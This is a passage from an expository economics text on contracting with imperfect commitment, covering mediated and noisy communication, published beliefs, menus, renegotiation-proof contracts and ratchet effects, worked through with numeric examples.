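The proof also fails when several agents have private information. Dropping one agent's messages changes what the others expect the principal to do, which can change whether they want to be honest. In Evans and Reiche's example, each of two agents is type a or type b. Agent 2 will reveal his type only if the principal is sometimes unsure about agent 1, because she takes the actions that reward agent 2's honesty only when she is unsure. In the best arrangement they give, agent 1 can say "a", "b" or something uninformative, and he is uninformative half the time. The total payoff is 1.625. With only two messages, he can create the same doubt only by sometimes sending one type's message when he is the other type, and the total is at most about 1.57. They also show that Bester and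 Strausz's result still holds with only one informed agent, provided that everyone values money linearly and the parties can make payments to each other at the start.

### Adding noise

A worker who lies half the time has to be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and this restricts the wages. *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (Bester and Strausz, 2003) puts a device between the worker and the principal. The worker reports his type honestly to the device, which sends the principal a message that may differ from his report.

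If the device turns "1" into "2" half the time, the principal holds the same beliefs as before and chooses the same speeds. But type 1 no longer picks the message, so he needs to break even only on average. With wages of 6.25 for message "1" and 18.75 for message "2", he gets 1.25 or −1.25 with equal odds. Type 2 is just willing to report honestly, and the principal's payoff rises from 27.5 to about 28.1. This works only if the worker cannot quit after hearing the message.

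### Publishing a belief

Doval and Skreta extend this idea to many periods, with a principal who can commit to this period's mechanism but not to the next one. They show that she needs only mechanisms in which the agent reports his type privately and the mechanism publishes a probability distribution over his types. The outcome for this period depends only on the published distribution. In equilibrium, the agent reports honestly, and the published distribution is the belief the principal should hold about his type.

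The principal chooses how much she will learn, just as she chooses prices. The two choices constrain each other, because an outcome tailored closely to the agent's type also reveals it. Doval and Skreta compare this to hidden action. The principal faces both an agent with private information and her own later self, whose choices she cannot control. The published belief works like the recommendation that Myerson's mediator gives to someone whose actions it cannot see.

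In the price example, let b(μ|θ) be the probability that the mechanism publishes the belief μ when the buyer reports value θ. At that belief, the buyer gets the service with probability q(μ) and pays x(μ) now. His payoff next period is W(μ, θ). The seller's mechanism has to satisfy four conditions.

- *Participation.* An honest buyer expects at least 0, so Σ b(μ|θ)[θq(μ) − x(μ) + W(μ, θ)] ≥ 0 for each θ.
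- *Honesty.* This sum does not rise if b(μ|θ′) replaces b(μ|θ).
- *Correct beliefs.* With equal odds at the start, μ = b(μ|3)/[b(μ|3) + b(μ|1)]. The published beliefs then average to the prior of 1/2.
- *Later optimality.* The next price is the one she will want at belief μ, which is 3 above 1/3 and 1 below it.

The participation and honesty conditions are the usual ones under commitment. The other two conditions replace the complicated mixed strategies that researchers previously had to track.

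The conditions also show that no mechanism, however elaborate, earns the seller more than 2.5. Her revenue is the value of the service to the buyer minus the payoff he keeps. A buyer with value 3 who reports 1 gains 2 whenever a buyer with value 1 would get the service now, and 2 more whenever that buyer would face a price of 1 later. Honesty requires her to leave him at least this much. Subtracting it, she gets at most

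q(4μ − 1) + 3μ − k(1 − μ)

at belief μ, where k is 1 if the next price is 1 and 0 if it is 3. If μ is at least 1/3, this is at most 7μ − 1, with q = 1 and k = 0. If μ is below 1/3, the next price has to be 1, and the amount is again no more than 7μ − 1. Since μ averages 1/2, she can expect at most 3.5 − 1 = 2.5, which she already gets by charging 1 and then 3.

### When rationing beats a posted price

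In other settings the extra freedom benefits the principal. Doval and Skreta consider a seller with one durable good and two periods to sell it. Skreta showed in 2006 that posted prices are best if the seller sees the buyer's message. If the good does not sell at the first price, the seller concludes that the buyer's value is low and cuts the price, which gives buyers with high values a reason to wait.

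She can avoid this by rationing. Some buyers who ask for the good at the first price do not get it, and under the mechanism she does not learn whether an unserved buyer asked for it. The remaining buyers then include some with high values, so she has a reason to keep the second price up. A rationed buyer may wish he had got the good at once, but he reports honestly because the lottery as a whole is better for him than the one he would face after a lie.

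Rationing delays the seller's sales to some of her best customers, so it helps only if both sides are patient. It beats a posted price only for discount factors close to 1 when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best scheme they find is a clearance sale, with a high price at which the buyer is certain to get the good and a lower one at which he may not. They consider only mechanisms with a single belief at which the seller delays the sale, so they do not prove that the clearance sale is the best of all mechanisms.

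Doval and Skreta also extend their theorem to Markov environments, in which the agent's type changes over time. The agent needs to report only his current type, and the principal adjusts the published belief for the chance that his type has changed since the report.

The ratchet effect is weaker when the buyer's value can change between periods. Suppose the buyer in the price example keeps his value with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches to the other one. A buyer with value 3 who pretends to have value 1 expects to gain 1.6 later instead of 2, so the seller can separate the two types with a first price of up to 1.4. If he keeps his value with probability 0.6, the seller charges 3 in the second period even after a report of 1, because the chance of a high value is then 0.4. A buyer with value 3 then gains nothing by hiding it, and the seller can charge 3 in both periods.

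### Menus for a continuum of types

Doval and Skreta's mechanism solves one commitment problem by assuming that the seller can commit not to look at the report inside it. Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, object that this assumption could undermine the contract's credibility if she still has access to the report. They return to the setting of Bester and Strausz, in which the principal sees what the agent tells her, and allow any set of types and any preferences.

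Their principal posts a menu of the things she can commit to instead of asking the agent for his type. The agent picks an item and recommends what she should do afterwards. With one principal, an outcome is possible exactly when every type is willing to take part, every type likes each pair of item and later action he might choose at least as much as any other pair on offer, and the principal wants to follow the recommendation, given what she learns from his choice. The argument does not involve counting messages, so Carathéodory's theorem is not necessary.

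The worker's contract with wages of 5 and 20 passes this test. Type 1 picks each wage half the time, recommending speed 5 with the first and speed 10 with the second, and the principal agrees. The contract with wages of 6.25 and 18.75 fails because type 1 would always pick 6.25 and speed 5. So the extra 0.6 that the principal earned from the noisy device was the value of committing not to see the report.

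The menu is a version of the taxation principle. Han and Xiong also extend it to several principals who deal with the same agent, and to principals with partial commitment, such as a legislature that can revise an agreed policy only within fixed limits.

### Contracts that both sides can change

Many contracts bind the principal unless the agent agrees to change them. This protects the agent from a worse deal, but the two can still agree to one they both prefer, and that can be enough to make the original plan fail.

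If each unit of care is worth 6 to the insurer and there is one driver of each type, her best contract under commitment pays the θ = 2 driver 10.125 for care 3 and the θ = 3 driver 3.375 for care 1.5, which leaves her 13.5. She limits the θ = 3 driver's care to 1.5 because asking for more, and paying him for it, would make his option more attractive to the θ = 2 driver. Once the θ = 3 driver has chosen his option, the other driver can no longer switch to it, so she can offer him 6 for care 2. This leaves him no worse off and gains her 0.375.

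A driver with θ = 2 foresees this. If he claims to have θ = 3, he now gets care 2 and a payment of 6, which is worth 2 to him, compared with only 1.125 under the original contract. To keep him honest, she has to raise his payment to 11. The result is the menu of 11 and 6, and she keeps 13. *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information* describes the same problem for an insurer and a firm whose choice of employment reveals its circumstances. Renegotiating helps both once the firm has revealed its information, but it violates the incentive conditions that led the firm to reveal it.

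The parties cannot rule out renegotiation with a contract clause, because US courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses. Judge Cardozo wrote in 1919, "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other."

Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, get around this with messages that stay private until the parties carry out the contract. In their model, a worker who dislikes risk chooses how hard to work, and the principal sees only whether the output is good or bad. To get him to work hard, she must pay more for good output, which exposes him to risk. After he has done the work, both would like to replace the bonus with a fixed wage. But if he expects that, he has no reason to work hard.

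In their contract, the worker can privately report that the principal has proposed a change. The contract then calls for a coin toss whose result only he sees. One result improves his original terms, and the other worsens them. He rejects her proposal if the terms have improved and accepts it if they have worsened. So the principal pays the better terms when he wins the toss, and when he loses, her own offer replaces the worse terms that would have saved her money. Proposing a change therefore costs her more than it gains her, so she never does it. The original contract runs as written, and she gets as much as she would with full commitment.

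The messages have to be private while she decides whether to make an offer, or she would tailor it to the coin. They have to become public when the contract takes effect, or nobody could enforce it. Attar and colleagues show that existing smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, can meet both requirements without a trusted third party. Their solution requires the original terms to stay in force until the worker gives them up, so it does not work for a driver whose insurer can write a new contract at renewal.

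### Many agents watching one principal

A principal who deals with many agents has another reason to keep her promises. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2025), in *Turning the Ratchet*, study an employer with many workers, each of whom knows privately whether he is efficient. She can commit only one period at a time, but everyone sees whether she keeps her promises. If she breaks a promise to a worker who has revealed that he is efficient, the others stop revealing anything.

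This threat works only while some information is still private. In the best contract that reveals any information, a new group of efficient workers therefore comes forward in every period, and eventually all of them do. The employer would like to pay each one his whole reward at once, since she can commit to today's payment but not to tomorrow's. But an inefficient worker could then claim to be efficient, take the money and leave, like the driver with θ = 3 who collected the bonus.

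The principal spreads the reward over several periods instead. Once a worker reveals that he is efficient, he initially produces more than the efficient amount and is paid enough to cover an inefficient worker's cost of producing it. Both output and pay then decline until she pays him only his own cost. When everyone is patient, this is better for her than learning nothing exactly when the value of future revelations exceeds the cost of the rewards she still owes and of the distorted output. With a single patient worker, Gerardi and Maestri found in 2020 that she learns nothing unless inefficient workers are rare.

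The threat depends on workers hearing about each other's treatment. Drivers rarely see one another's renewal prices, but US rules that require insurers to publish how they set prices could serve the same purpose if people read what the insurers publish.
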